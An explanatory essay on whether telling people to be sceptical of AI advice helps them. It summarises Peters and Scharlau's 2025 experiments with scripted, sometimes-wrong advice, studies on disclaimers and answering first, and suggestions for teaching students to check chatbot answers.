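A student who has learned only that "AI makes mistakes" has as much reason to doubt a right answer as a wrong one. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) tested whether urging people to be sceptical helps them use advice that is sometimes wrong. They ran four experiments at Paderborn University in Germany and online, with 131 people in total. In two, participants sorted geometric shapes into two types by rules they had to work out from examples. In the other two, they judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated.

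Participants first sorted 216 images alone. In a later session, they sorted images with advice that they believed came from an AI. The researchers had written the advice themselves, so they knew when it was wrong. At first, about 90 percent of the advice was right. That share fell in steps to 45 percent in the middle of the session and then returned to 90 percent.

One group read that the AI was very good at the task but could make some errors, and that they should use its advice. The other group read much the same, but also that human intuition is a useful guide to AI errors and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. The researchers offered the best performers €40 bonuses, which gave participants some reason to be careful.

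Peters and Scharlau measured performance with d′, the score Clerc and colleagues used in the French experiment. Here it measures how well people told the two kinds of image apart. The table shows changes from the session without advice.

| Change in d′ | Neutral instruction | Sceptical instruction |
|---|---|---|
| All advice | +0.89 | +0.85 |
| When the advice was right | +1.5 | +1.4 |
| When the advice was wrong | −0.68 | −0.64 |

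The sceptical group gained slightly less from correct advice, and the analysis found no clear reduction in the harm from wrong advice. The instruction helped in only one of the four experiments. These effects are small, and the two groups accepted advice about equally often, so the instruction seems to have been mostly ineffective, with only slight harm. Peters says in a summary by TRR 318, the research centre behind the study, that it had "hardly any impact on the use of advice given by AI."

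Participants noticed when the advice got much worse. Their trust fell and didn't recover when the advice improved, but they went back to using it as effectively as before. A questionnaire at the end would have suggested lasting caution that their decisions didn't show. In a follow-up, Peters, Biermeier and Scharlau (2025) found that wrong AI answers reduced people's capacity for visual attention, but found no sign that this helped them judge the answers.

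All the participants were adults, and those in the laboratory were university students. Younger pupils might follow an instruction to be sceptical more obediently, which could make them reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones. The instruction to be sceptical came only at the start, like a single warning lesson in September.

Some researchers therefore distinguish useful distrust from general suspicion. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (2025) cites research in which people trust and distrust the same system at once. For example, a student might trust a chatbot to explain photosynthesis but distrust its references. Teaching that kind of distrust means telling students which tasks AI gets wrong. The Australian health lessons are the best example so far of short lessons that did this.

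A chatbot could also show warnings during use instead of only beforehand. Peters and Scharlau cite two 2024 studies of such disclaimers. Metzger and colleagues found that a disclaimer before the conversation didn't change people's attitudes to the chatbot's output. Bo and colleagues found that disclaimers visible throughout the interaction reduced over-reliance. The studies differed in other ways, so timing may not explain the different results. A permanent notice also gives the same warning about every answer, and users may stop reading it. A warning that appears only beside an unsupported citation or an unusually doubtful claim would be more useful, if the software can identify them.

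### Missing knowledge

A student who doesn't know a subject may see nothing in an answer that needs checking. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes how instant, fluent AI answers can remove the sense of difficulty that normally makes people stop and think, especially novices. A beginner may read a chatbot's neat paragraph on entropy without noticing that she is confused, whereas struggling through a textbook chapter would have made her aware of it.

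Subject knowledge helped in most of the student studies, but it isn't always enough. The film experiments randomly assigned people to answer with or without AI, so the two groups should have known about the same amount. Without payment, people with no AI got 27.5 percent of the answers right, while people with AI answered more questions and got only 9.2 percent right. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that some people accepted the AI's wrong answers in place of right ones they had or could have reached. Some may never have tried to remember the film.

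Writing down an answer before seeing the AI's should help in such cases, because a person who has already written "white and red" will notice when the AI gives a different colour. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this in 2021 as one of three ways to make people think before accepting AI advice. Together the three designs reduced over-reliance compared with only showing the AI's explanations, but people liked the most effective designs least. This dislike may be a problem in schools too, since Estonian students complained when the AI Leap app asked them questions before answering theirs.

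Making people ask for the AI's answer isn't enough. In the film experiments, unpaid participants pressed a button for AI advice on more than five of the six questions on average. A school chatbot would have to ask students to type an attempt first, and they could still type anything to get past it. Some people in the Aalto study said they worked out their own answers and used ChatGPT only to check them, but Fernandes and colleagues saw no sign that these people scored higher or judged their scores better. Because these people chose to work this way, the comparison is weak evidence against requiring an attempt first.

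Answering first can't help a student who has no idea what the answer is. She needs to learn the subject. None of these experiments taught the subject to only one of two groups and then compared how they handled AI advice. The shapes task came closest, since everyone practised the sorting rules with feedback. The sceptical instruction then helped in the laboratory version but not online, so practice didn't reliably make scepticism useful. Peters and Scharlau suggest repeating the experiment with experts, who may be better at knowing when to distrust the AI.

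Students may also not know what to do when something seems wrong. The French workshop, the most direct evidence here about school pupils, suggests that practice can teach them to act on their doubts.

A teacher could combine both kinds of knowledge at the end of a topic. After a unit on blood circulation, for instance, students could explain from memory how blood moves through the heart, then compare their explanation with several AI answers, some of them wrong. They would look up each disagreement in the textbook and find out at once whether they or the chatbot had made the mistake. They would know the subject well enough to notice some of the errors, and they would also learn which correct answers they had rejected too quickly.
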